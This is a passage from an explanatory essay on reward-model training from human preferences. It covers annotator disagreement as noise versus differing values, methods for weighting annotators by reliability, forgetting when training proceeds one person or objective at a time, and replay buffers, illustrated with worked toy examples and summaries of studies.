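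Which role fits the annotators depends on what makes an answer right, and Coyne calls this "effectively a metaethical question". Whether a dose of medicine is toxic doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but whether a phrase is offensive depends on what some community thinks. Coyne rules out the evidence role, leaving extension and authority, when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter.

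Moral disagreements are hard to classify as error or a difference in values, because philosophers disagree about what moral judgments are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, an annotator can be mistaken about whether an answer is cruel, and pooling could in principle reduce the error. That would require annotators who do better than chance and err independently, but people who grew up with the same moral outlook may well share their mistakes.

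Relativists hold that moral claims are true relative to a community's standards. If so, sampling a community is a good way to learn its standards, but pooling two communities averages the answers to two different questions. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts. In the simplest version of that view, there is no moral fact for a majority to be right about, so pooling can be defended only as a fair or useful procedure.

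Even moral realism wouldn't settle every disagreement. Coyne considers whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne still treats the choice as a matter for authority, because declining to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Much of what annotators judge also isn't moral, such as style, which Coyne leaves largely to the developer because it has a stake in how its product talks.

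### What agreement rates can show

Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four outputs, where random guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired annotators only 38% of the time when judging how positive a text was, and 46% of the time on Reddit summaries. The researchers had designed the tasks, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they disagreed with each other. They cited the lack of a clear right answer, especially when outputs were similar. Their lower agreement with the hired annotators could be due to different standards or less careful work.

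An agreement rate like InstructGPT's could come from noise alone or from differences in taste alone. If all of InstructGPT's annotators had the same preferences and each label had a 16% chance of being a slip, two annotators would agree when both were right or both slipped, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Agreement would also be about 73% if nobody ever slipped but, on every question, 84% of people wanted one answer and 16% wanted the other.

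Asking the same person twice can separate these cases. If nobody slips, all repeated answers match, but if people do slip, only 73% match. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, includes a small retest. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

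The ten participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). When they had first rated an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". They were judging answers to their own questions, so the inconsistency can't come from guessing what somebody else wanted. Some of the mismatches may be mild, since participants could also answer "about the same". With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

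A person's own inconsistency limits what disagreement with other people can show. Suppose two people choose the short answer with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and each answer is an independent draw. Then

average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (q₁ − q₂)²

On the cold-medicine question, Ana would match her own earlier answer 82% of the time and Ben would match his 68% of the time, an average of 75%. They would agree with each other 26% of the time. The gap between 75% and 26% is 0.49, the square of the 0.7 difference between their choice probabilities. This gap is zero for two people with identical tastes, however noisy their answers are, so two people's disagreement is evidence of different tastes only if it exceeds their average disagreement with themselves.

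This formula gives a retest rate of 68% for someone who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time. Two such people with identical tastes would disagree 32% of the time, more often than InstructGPT's annotators did. The tasks and the people were too different to subtract one figure from the other, but noise of this size would be more than enough to explain all the disagreement in InstructGPT's labels without any difference in values.

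A retest detects only random error, though. An annotator who always mistakes length for thoroughness gives the same wrong label both times, and looks as consistent as someone who really prefers long answers. Agreement between the two rounds can also be inflated when annotators remember their first labels, and it falls when they really change their minds.

Because of the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" judgments to train and test its model. This makes sense if weak preferences are mostly noise, but it also removes cases in which people really see little difference between two answers.

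### Several acceptable answers

Some disagreement may exist only because annotators have to pick one winner. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can reasonably be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

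On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three judges. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers with real support, and that disagreement in a plural society may come from different cultural or historical perspectives.

The 79% doesn't rule out noise. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judge had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of getting at least two acceptances, and at least two of the three responses would have gotten that many on about 80% of prompts.

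Random acceptance could also explain why response A won most often when Chua and colleagues kept only the most accepted response for each prompt. A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. If acceptance were random and ties went to the earlier letter, the expected numbers would be about 56, 31 and 19. A's lead may therefore come mostly from tie-breaking.

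None of this means that the judges answered at random. They wrote a reason for each rating, and those reasons are better evidence of different frames than the counts are. The study shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

### Different thresholds

Annotators may also agree on what an item contains but use different thresholds for labelling it. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for this in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social-media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice.

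The annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were purely between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this as a sign that annotators have different thresholds for hate, but noise would also produce many disagreements of this kind. If the three labels are steps on one scale, a small error moves a post to a neighbouring label, and "offensive", the middle label, has a neighbour on each side. Consistent with this, posts labelled offensive had the highest rate of disagreement, at 67.9%.

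The highlighted words are more informative. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words that both annotators highlighted, divided by the number that either did. In these boundary cases, average overlap was 0.586 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for those who chose the same label, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This is evidence against careless reading, but it doesn't show that each annotator's threshold is stable. The same person might label the same example differently a week later, and the dataset has no repeat labels to test this.

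Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, they can't separate noise from real differences in threshold, because a 2–1 split might mean that one person misread the post. They also can't tell a cultural difference from a personal quirk, because the dataset doesn't record the annotators' backgrounds.

Treating the majority as correct still led to more confident mistakes. When the model trained on majority labels got a boundary case wrong, its average confidence was 71%, compared with about 50% for a model with a separate output for each annotator. The model with separate outputs was no more accurate on the contested posts.

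### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If disagreement is mostly error, developers can do better than a simple average by giving accurate annotators more weight, but it is hard to tell who is accurate without known correct answers.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) infers each annotator's accuracy from how their labels vary with other people's. If annotators' errors are independent, their labels are correlated only because each person's labels are correlated with the truth, so a more accurate annotator's labels correlate more strongly with everyone else's. Every annotator labels the same pairs, and the method computes the covariance between each two annotators' labels. It takes each annotator's weight from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, then adds up the weighted votes on each pair.

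In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, the weighted vote beat a plain majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by less than 4 percentage points. The gain was larger when annotators differed more in accuracy.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* learns a trust number for each annotator together with the shared scores, and doesn't need annotators to label the same pairs. All scores start equal and everyone starts with the same trust, so the first training step is ordinary pooling and the larger group determines which way the scores move. An annotator's trust then rises if their labels agree with the scores, and falls below zero if they consistently disagree. In simulations, the method recovered the right ranking in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one who reversed the truth, but never with one reliable annotator and three who reversed it.

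One objection is that a minority with different values also disagrees consistently with everyone else. If 11 annotators like Ana and four like Ben label the cold-medicine question equally often, pooling gives a gap of 0.91 in favour of the short answer. Signed trust reverses the minority's labels, as it did with Ben alone, so they no longer moderate the score and the gap rises to Ana's own 2.20.

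When a simulated adversary reversed only some of its labels, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gave it little weight and didn't flip its labels. A minority with consistent preferences would therefore fare worse than an inconsistent one, because its votes would be reversed rather than just given less weight. The paper states that the method follows the majority and doesn't guarantee correctness, and it suggests that future work use external anchors to fix the direction of the scores. Questions with known answers could be anchors for medical facts, but on a matter of taste somebody would have to choose which answer counts as correct.

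Chhan and colleagues address the problem more directly. The weighting method they borrow includes a test for "cartels", small groups that try to steer the result away from the truth, and they use it to detect minorities with different goals. In one simulation, 11 annotators wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero. In a crowd of 150, they grouped people by weight and estimated labels for each group separately. The estimated labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

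So developers can also use the weights that would sideline a minority to find it. This works only when the groups disagree about the outputs. After more training, the robot satisfied both groups, their labels stopped conflicting, and the weights could no longer be used to distinguish them. The annotators were simulated, and the method doesn't show whether a group it finds has different values or a shared misunderstanding. Chhan and colleagues leave open what a developer should do with the minority's labels, but suggest balancing the groups' rewards or learning a separate one for each.

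Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality instead of one overall verdict, and choosing the annotators' role for each. A developer could then give Ben less weight on drug doses if he often gets them wrong, and still give full weight to his preference for detailed answers. To train a policy on a single score, the developer would have to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to style. Coyne accepts that this raises the same question again, since that weighting could come from the developers, from evidence or from a representative panel.

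## Does training on one person after another erase the earlier preferences?

It does when the two people conflict, and it doesn't take long. Suppose a reward model has learned Ana's answer to the cold-medicine question, so the gap between the short answer S and the long answer L is 2.20, and training then continues on Ben's labels alone. Ben chooses S 20% of the time. Averaged over the noise in his clicks, the slope of his loss at a gap of g is

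σ(g) − 0.2

The slope is the model's predicted chance that the annotator picks S, minus Ben's actual chance. Each training step multiplies the slope by a step size and subtracts the result from the gap. With a step size of 1, the gap changes as follows.

| Steps on Ben's labels | Gap r(S) − r(L) | Predicted chance of S | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 82% | 0.62 |
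| 2 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 59% | 0.39 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 49.5% | 0.30 |

After four steps on Ben's labels, the long answer scores higher, which is the reverse of what Ana wanted. The score gap reaches −1.02 after ten steps and keeps moving towards −1.39, the value for a model trained only on Ben's labels. A smaller step size only slows this down. The loss on Ben's labels has a single minimum, so once training converges, the score no longer depends on Ana's labels.

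If the model is trained on Ben's labels first, the gap is −1.39 when training on Ana's labels begins. Her labels reverse its sign in three steps, and it ends at 2.20. In either order, the final gap reflects the preferences of the person whose labels came last. Pooling equal amounts of data from Ana and Ben gives a gap of 0.20 whatever the order.

During sequential training, the score also passes through 0.20, the same score pooling gives, between the third and fourth steps on Ben's labels. So when training stops early, the step size and the number of steps affect how much each person's preferences count, much as each person's share of the data does in pooling. A developer who chose those settings for speed or stability would also be changing how much Ana's preferences count.

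### Damage through shared weights

Ana and Ben don't have to judge the same question for Ben's training to affect Ana's preferences. In the earlier toy model with three weights, Ben's travel labels cut Ana's medical gap from 2.20 to 0.95. A simple rule gives the size of that effect. In a linear model, the gap on a pair is a weighted sum of the pair's features, and a training step on Ben's pair changes each weight in proportion to the matching feature. The effect on Ana's pair is therefore

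change in Ana's gap = −(step size) × (slope on Ben's pair) × (a · b)

Here a and b are the features of Ana's and Ben's pairs, and a · b is their overlap, found by multiplying matching features and adding the results. In the toy model, the features correspond to the general, medical and travel weights, in that order. Ana's medical pairs have features (1, 1, 0) and Ben's travel pairs have (1, 0, 1). Their overlap is 1, and the overlap of Ben's pair with itself is 2, so training on Ben's pairs moves Ana's gap half as far as Ben's. If the overlap were 0, Ana's gap wouldn't move.

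A larger overlap can reverse the preference learned from Ana. Suppose the general feature is 2 instead of 1, so the features are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Training on Ana's labels until the medical gap is 2.20 also produces a travel gap of 1.76. Training on Ben's labels then lowers the travel gap by 3.14, to −1.39, and the medical gap by four fifths as much, to −0.32. The model now favours long answers on medicine, although the only person who judged medicine prefers short ones. Different values of the same three weights could have fitted both people.

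Overlap can also help. If Ben liked short answers on travel as much as Ana does on medicine, training on her labels would have already moved the model toward fitting his. In a neural network, the gradients of the two gaps correspond to a and b. These gradients change during training, so the rule holds only for small steps.

### Measuring what training has erased

To measure forgetting, a developer holds back some pairs from each annotator and tests the model on all of them after every stage. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, write the accuracy on task j after training on task i as a_ij. With people in place of tasks and T stages in total,

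forgetting for person j = a_jj − a_Tj

Forgetting for one person is the model's accuracy on their preferences just after their turn in training, minus that accuracy at the end. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines forgetting the same way and notes that a negative value means later training helped with the earlier task. This is called backward transfer.

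On the cold-medicine question, the table for Ana and Ben looks like this.

| After training on | Accuracy on Ana's held-back pairs | Accuracy on Ben's held-back pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% |

Ana's forgetting is 80 percentage points. All of it happens at the fourth step, although the gap had been shrinking since the first.

The second toy model, with medical and travel prompts and the larger overlap, produces the same four accuracies as the first. Its loss is pure interference, while the first model's is pure conflict, so distinguishing them requires another test, which is to train on both people's pairs together. On separate topics, joint training reaches 90% for Ana and 80% for Ben. On the shared question, every possible score gives either 90% for Ana and 20% for Ben, or 10% for Ana and 80% for Ben. Any loss that joint training avoids is therefore interference.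 The rest could be conflict, or the network could be too small or undertrained.

A table with a column for each person also needs a lot of data per person. With 100 held-out pairs per person and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so a fall of five points could easily be due to chance.

### Two objectives in turn

Bhandari and colleagues filled in such a table for eight training runs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes the earlier formula that turns scores into a trained policy's probabilities, and solves it for the score:

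implicit reward = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference model it started from, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. (This β is the inverse of the one in the earlier discussion of pooling, where a larger value meant a harder push towards high scores.) The last term cancels when two answers share a prompt. Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

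loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen) / π(rejected)) − log(π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected))])

DPO applies a reward model's loss directly to a policy, so the experiment is relevant here. The margin is the expression inside σ. In these runs β was 0.3, so a margin of 0.69 means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are ten times what they were in the reference model.

Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training only small added matrices, with about 1% as many weights as the model. They took two objectives from each of four datasets and trained on them in both orders, with one pass through up to 9,000 pairs per stage. They reset the reference model for training at the start of each stage, but measured every result against the original model. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which training raised the model's preference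 for the chosen answer over the rejected one, so the original model scores 50% by definition.

The table shows how accuracy changed on the objective trained first. The "second alone" column gives the accuracy on that objective when the model had trained only on the second one, measured after the first stage of the run in the opposite order.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | After first | After both | Second alone | Margin after first, then after both |
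|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% | 0.93, 0.71 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% | 0.73, 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% | 4.05, 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 0.93, 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% | 14.07, 16.93 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% | 0.62, 1.23 |
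| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 8.20, 15.11 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.3% | 5.33, 13.11 |

On HH-RLHF, training on helpfulness after harmlessness reduced the harmless margin (the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers) by 23.6%, and the reverse order reduced the helpful margin by 68.8%. In the reverse order, the odds favouring the chosen answer on helpfulness comparisons typically fell from about 11:1 to about 2:1. Accuracy on both objectives stayed above 50%, so the second stage didn't erase the preferences learned in the first.

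On UltraFeedback, training on honesty second improved accuracy on instruction-following, the first objective. A model trained only on honesty scored 85.8% on instruction-following, so the two objectives seem to reward much the same answers. Across all eight runs, accuracy on the first objective fell in five. In those five, a model trained only on the second objective scored about 51% or lower on the first, while in the other three it scored at least 73%. If this pattern holds for people, a developer could get an early warning of forgetting by training a model only on Ben's pairs and testing it on Ana's. Eight runs with a single random seed are weak evidence that this would work.

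The PKU-SafeRLHF results suggest that the strength of a preference also matters. Many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, and training on them produced a margin about 15 times as large as on HH-RLHF. Later training on helpfulness did not weaken that margin. When the model was trained on helpfulness first and harmlessness second, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 9.9 points while its average helpfulness margin doubled. This can happen when the margin rises a lot on a minority of pairs and falls slightly below zero on many others. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence of damage.

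Averages can also hide which pairs changed. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs had gained margin and the rest had lost it. The biggest losses were in the quarter of pairs that the model had been most confident about. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since pairs with unusually high margins after the first stage would tend to fall back anyway. But on UltraFeedback, the pairs that the model had been most confident about gained the most, so regression can't explain every result.

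### Does the last objective win?

In the calculation with Ana and Ben, the last person's preferences completely override the earlier person's. In Bhandari and colleagues' results, by contrast, reversing the training order changed an objective's final accuracy by at most 3.8 points across all four datasets. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness accuracy reached 66.1% when the model trained on nothing else, but ended at 55.4% when helpfulness came first and 57.8% when it came last. Harmlessness accuracy reached 67.0% alone, but ended at 61.4% when harmlessness came first and 59.7% when it came last, so coming last gave it no advantage.

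Most of the apparent forgetting on HH-RLHF is therefore a shortfall that each objective also showed when it was trained last. The two objectives may conflict, so that no model could match both sets of single-objective results. Or one pass through the data may have been too short for the second objective to overcome the effect of training on the first, in which case longer training would have favoured whichever came last. A run on both objectives mixed together would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

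There is some theoretical reason to expect worse results from training in stages. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) studies a related case, in which a model is trained both to imitate example answers and with DPO. It proves that training on one objective after the other is suboptimal, and proposes alternating between them instead.

### Why the gradients matter

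The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the second objective damaged the first by directly undoing it, their gradients would point in opposite directions. They do in the one-number model of Ana and Ben. As soon as the gap drops below 2.20, training on Ana's labels raises it and training on Ben's lowers it.

Bhandari and colleagues checked for this during the second stage by measuring the cosine of the angle between the two objectives' gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The averages for the eight runs ranged from −0.007 to 0.028. The overall change in the weights during the second stage was also almost at right angles to what the model had learned in the first stage, and only 4.5% to 16.1% as large.

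This rules out the simplest account, in which each update mostly reverses an earlier one, but it doesn't show that the objectives are independent. A second stage can move the weights in a direction that at first barely affects the first objective and still end up making the model worse at it, just as a ball at the bottom of a bowl starts on level ground but goes uphill if moved far enough in any direction. Bhandari and colleagues suggest indirect causes of this kind, including drift and the lack of further exposure to the earlier data.

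The measurement also lacks a control, such as the cosine between gradients from two batches of the same objective. That cosine might be near zero too, because small-batch gradients are noisy and there are about 84 million trainable weights. Without this comparison, a value of −0.007 is hard to interpret. Each run has only five to eight measurements.

One proposed remedy for forgetting, used to train the image reward model *HPSv3++*, removes the part of the gradient from new preference data that conflicts with the gradient from old data. At a cosine of −0.007, the conflicting part is less than 1% of the new gradient's length, so this correction would barely have changed Bhandari and colleagues' updates.

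Each stage of this experiment trained the model on a different objective rather than a different person's preferences. Two annotators who follow the same instructions probably agree on most criteria and differ on a minority of pairs, so they might be more like the two UltraFeedback objectives than the two HH-RLHF objectives, though this experiment can't test that.

### A robot's reward model

More direct evidence about reward models comes from robotics. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with reward models that had learned a basic task, then fine-tuned them on a small set of preferences about style. In one simulated task, a robot arm had learned to close a drawer, and 200 new preferences favoured closing it from the right.

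After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high scores to only a narrow range of situations. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side but could push the table instead of the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

The paper's remedy is to freeze the original reward model and learn a small correction. For each layer with weights W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and the only weights that change during training. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights, while B and A together have 8,192 at the paper's rank of 16. The correction starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same scores as the original.

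Policies trained with the low-rank correction did better on the original task than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 simulated comparisons, which covered six tasks with two amounts of preference data each. For pressing a button with 200 new preferences, the return (total reward) on the original task was 1,044 with the correction and 210 with ordinary fine-tuning. For the drawer with 200 preferences, the returns were 3,576 with the correction and 2,971 without it, a less convincing gap because both figures varied by more than 850 across five runs.

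The low-rank method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both style and the original task in eight of the 12 comparisons. In the other four, including the drawer with 200 preferences, ordinary fine-tuning scored better on style, so the low-rank method kept the old behaviour just by learning less of the new one. Marta and colleagues also found that giving the correction more weight improved style but worsened performance on the original task, so the developer still has to choose a balance.

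They then tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, which had learned to follow a person and now had to follow from one particular side. The robot got within half a metre of the target position in 65% of 20 trials with the low-rank method and 10% with ordinary fine-tuning. SURF, a method that generates extra preference data, reached 75%, but the robot nearly collided with the person in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the low-rank method.

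This damage looks like interference. A program generated the new preferences by judging behaviour on the sum of the original reward and the style reward, so a single score could have reflected both. The fine-tuned model lost the original task because a few hundred comparisons covered only a small part of what the robot could do, and training on them also changed the scores for the rest of its behaviour.

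Low-rank training alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Bhandari and colleagues also used low-rank matrices, but their second stage kept changing the same matrices that held the first objective. Marta and colleagues froze the weights that held what the model learned first, so removing the correction would restore the original scores exactly. Neither approach can resolve a conflict between preferences, though. With the correction on, the model still has only one score gap for the cold-medicine question.

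The preferences also didn't come from different people. Marta and colleagues answered the real-robot queries themselves. They say this made no difference, but their answers expressed a preference they had specified in advance.

### Does supervised training forget more?

A reward model learns by supervised training on fixed labels, which some researchers think causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter language model learning maths, science questions and tool use, and on a robot policy. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task only by losing some older abilities, which reinforcement learning left nearly intact.

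Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by where the training examples come from. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the model shifts towards answers it was already fairly likely to give. Supervised training shifts it towards answers from other sources, which may be very different from anything it would have written. They measured the shift as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

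The small experiment also showed that supervised training doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the model already predicted, supervised training caused less forgetting.

SimPO is the most similar to reward-model training of the four methods that Shenfeld and colleagues compared on the science questions. It trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers with a logistic loss much like the Bradley–Terry one. Its forgetting resembled that of ordinary supervised training, so learning from rejected answers as well as chosen ones offered no obvious protection against forgetting. But SimPO trains a policy, and the experiments didn't include a reward model.

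The finding may not carry over in full. Reinforcement learning had an advantage because many answers were equally correct and it could settle on the one nearest to the starting model. On a question where Ana and Ben conflict, the only way to match Ben's labels is to predict a 20% chance, and no training method can do that while keeping Ana's 90%.

When Ana and Ben judge different topics, the divergence on Ben's topic doesn't determine how much the model loses on Ana's. In the first toy model, general, medical and travel weights of −0.14, 1.10 and −1.24 give almost exactly the same travel gap as weights of 0, 2.20 and −1.39, so both versions have moved equally far on travel prompts. On medicine, the first set of weights has lost more than half of Ana's gap, while the second has lost none of it.

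Luo and colleagues make the same objection about policies. They argue that forgetting comes from changes in behaviour on the old task, and that changes on the new task are a good guide only when the two tasks are similar. They prove that

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B √(HD / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token between the old and new policies, measured on the old task. Small changes on the old task therefore guarantee little forgetting, although large ones don't guarantee that forgetting will occur. For a reward model, the natural equivalent is how much its predictions change on Ana's pairs.

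They also tested how well reinforcement learning retains older tasks by training a 4-billion-parameter model on five image-reasoning tasks in turn. With supervised training, average accuracy fell from 62.8% just after training on each task to 40.3% after all five. With GSPO, a reinforcement learning method, it fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. Reinforcement learning also lost accuracy, but less than supervised training, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect.

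### Real annotators in turn

Searches of arXiv found no study that trains one reward model on the preferences of real people, one person after another, and reports how well it retains each person's preferences, though such a study may exist elsewhere. The survey *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) treats adding new demographic groups to a model's training as a case of learning new preferences while keeping old ones, and notes the lack of standard benchmarks for it. *COPR* (2024) introduced a benchmark for learning human preferences in sequence, but its stages are tasks rather than people, and it evaluates the policy rather than the reward model.

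The closest evidence from a reward model in commercial use comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated updates to chat models in production. It reports the accuracy of successive versions of a reward model on successive batches of preference data. Before a version had trained on a batch, its accuracy was about 55–60% on static chat data and 50–55% on interactive chat data. On the newest batch in its training set, one version reached 74.2% on static data and 66.9% on interactive data. Accuracy on older batches stayed stable or improved slightly.

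That is encouraging, but each version's name gives only the latest batch in its training set, which suggests that the older batches stayed in. If so, we can learn little from the result about what happens when training continues without them. The batches are also divided by date, so we can't tell from the table whether any one annotator's preferences survived.

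## How much does keeping the earlier data help?

Replay, which means mixing earlier annotators' pairs into later training, can cure interference. Under conflict, it only sets how much each person's preferences count. A typical version works like this:

1. After Ana's turn, the developer stores some or all of her pairs in a buffer.
2. During Ben's turn, each training batch combines his new pairs with a random draw from the buffer.
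3. The model takes a training step on the combined loss.
4. Some of Ben's pairs then enter the buffer, replacing older ones if it is full.

*Pareto Continual Learning* (2025) gives the combined loss as

loss = λ × (loss on new pairs) + (1 − λ) × (loss on stored pairs)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Ana's weight in later training is 1 − λ, however few of her pairs the buffer holds. Call this weight ρ. Drawing a fraction ρ of every batch from the buffer and averaging over the batch has the same effect.

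On the cold-medicine question, the result is the same as pooling when Ana's share of the labels is ρ. The predicted chance of the short answer S settles at 0.2 + 0.7ρ.

| Ana's share of later training (ρ) | Predicted chance of S | Gap r(S) − r(L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 5% | 23.5% | −1.18 |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 3/7, or about 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 76% | 1.15 |

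The developer's choice of ρ sets Ana's and Ben's voting weights, and Ana's preference prevails only when ρ exceeds 3/7. If Ben supplies 1,000 pairs, the training mix needs more than 750 of Ana's. A buffer of 100 of her pairs is enough if each appears at least eight times for every pass through Ben's data.

Replay does much more when Ana judges only medicine and Ben only travel. In the toy model with a general, a medical and a travel weight, some settings of the weights fit both people exactly. Training reaches one of them for any ρ above zero, and ρ affects only how long that takes. With ρ at 10% and a step size of 1, the medical gap falls from 2.20 to 1.14 in seven steps, because Ana's pairs have no effect until the model starts to fit them badly. The gap then takes about 100 more steps to climb back to 2.0. Without replay, it would have settled at 0.95. A developer who watched only Ben's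 accuracy might stop too early and leave much of this loss unrepaired.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) tested whether replay preserves learned rewards. An agent learned several tasks in turn, while part of its network learned to predict reward and training kept replaying old experience. The researchers measured the difference between the reward predicted at moments of success and at moments that earned nothing. On a task the agent always forgot how to perform, this difference ended at 99%, 106% and 101% of its original size in three runs. The researchers had predicted that the reward predictor would forget. Without replay, later tasks completely overwrote the network's internal representations. The rewards came from the environment, so the experiment tested retention across tasks, not disagreement between people.

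### Dividing the buffer between people

With more than two annotators, the developer also has to divide the replay among the earlier ones. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, gives every task so far an equal part of a fixed buffer, so that recent tasks don't crowd out old ones. With this split, the newest annotator can still get more weight than the others. If half of each batch is replay, the tenth annotator gets 50% of the weight and each of the nine earlier ones gets 5.6%. To weight everyone equally, the developer would have to set the replay share to 50% when the second annotator arrives and raise it to 90% by the tenth.

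A buffer that replaces stored pairs at random quickly loses early annotators' data. Suppose it holds 1,000 of Ana's pairs, and each new pair replaces a randomly chosen old one. About 370 of Ana's pairs remain after another person adds 1,000, and about 50 remain after three other people have each added 1,000. A developer can repeat those 50 often enough to restore Ana's weight, but they may no longer cover all the topics she judged. Replay can protect a topic only if the buffer contains something related to it.

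Another approach is to adjust the replay share according to the model's errors. *Replay on Demand* (2026) does this for continued pretraining, in which a language model is trained further on new text. It measures how far the loss on old data has risen above the original model's loss, and replays more when the rise is larger. The paper notes that this detects forgetting only where it raises the loss on the available replay data.

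The rule would work well for annotators if Ana and Ben judged different topics, because the loss on Ana's pairs would return to normal once the model had learned to fit both. On the cold-medicine question, any move towards Ben's answer raises the loss on Ana's pairs, and no amount of replay can bring it back to normal while the model also fits Ben. The rule would treat this conflict as forgetting and increase Ana's share, so the rule's settings would help determine whose answer the model favours.

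### The cost of keeping everything

The simplest way to give everyone an equal vote is to keep all the pairs and retrain from scratch whenever a new person arrives. Suppose ten annotators supply 1,000 pairs each. The first training run uses 1,000 pairs, the second 2,000 and the tenth 10,000. One pass through the data in every run (one epoch) adds up to

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 pairs

Training on only the new data each time would take 10,000 pairs. When the earlier data is kept, the total grows with the square of the number of annotators, so 100 annotators would take 5.05 million pairs, compared with 100,000 using only the new data. Retraining after every tenth annotator would reduce the 5.05 million to 550,000, but some people would have to wait for their preferences to count.

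The computation required is one obstacle to full retraining. The first version of *COPR*, a method for learning preferences in sequence, also cites data privacy as a reason to avoid it. An annotator might withdraw consent, or a company might release a reward model without its training data.

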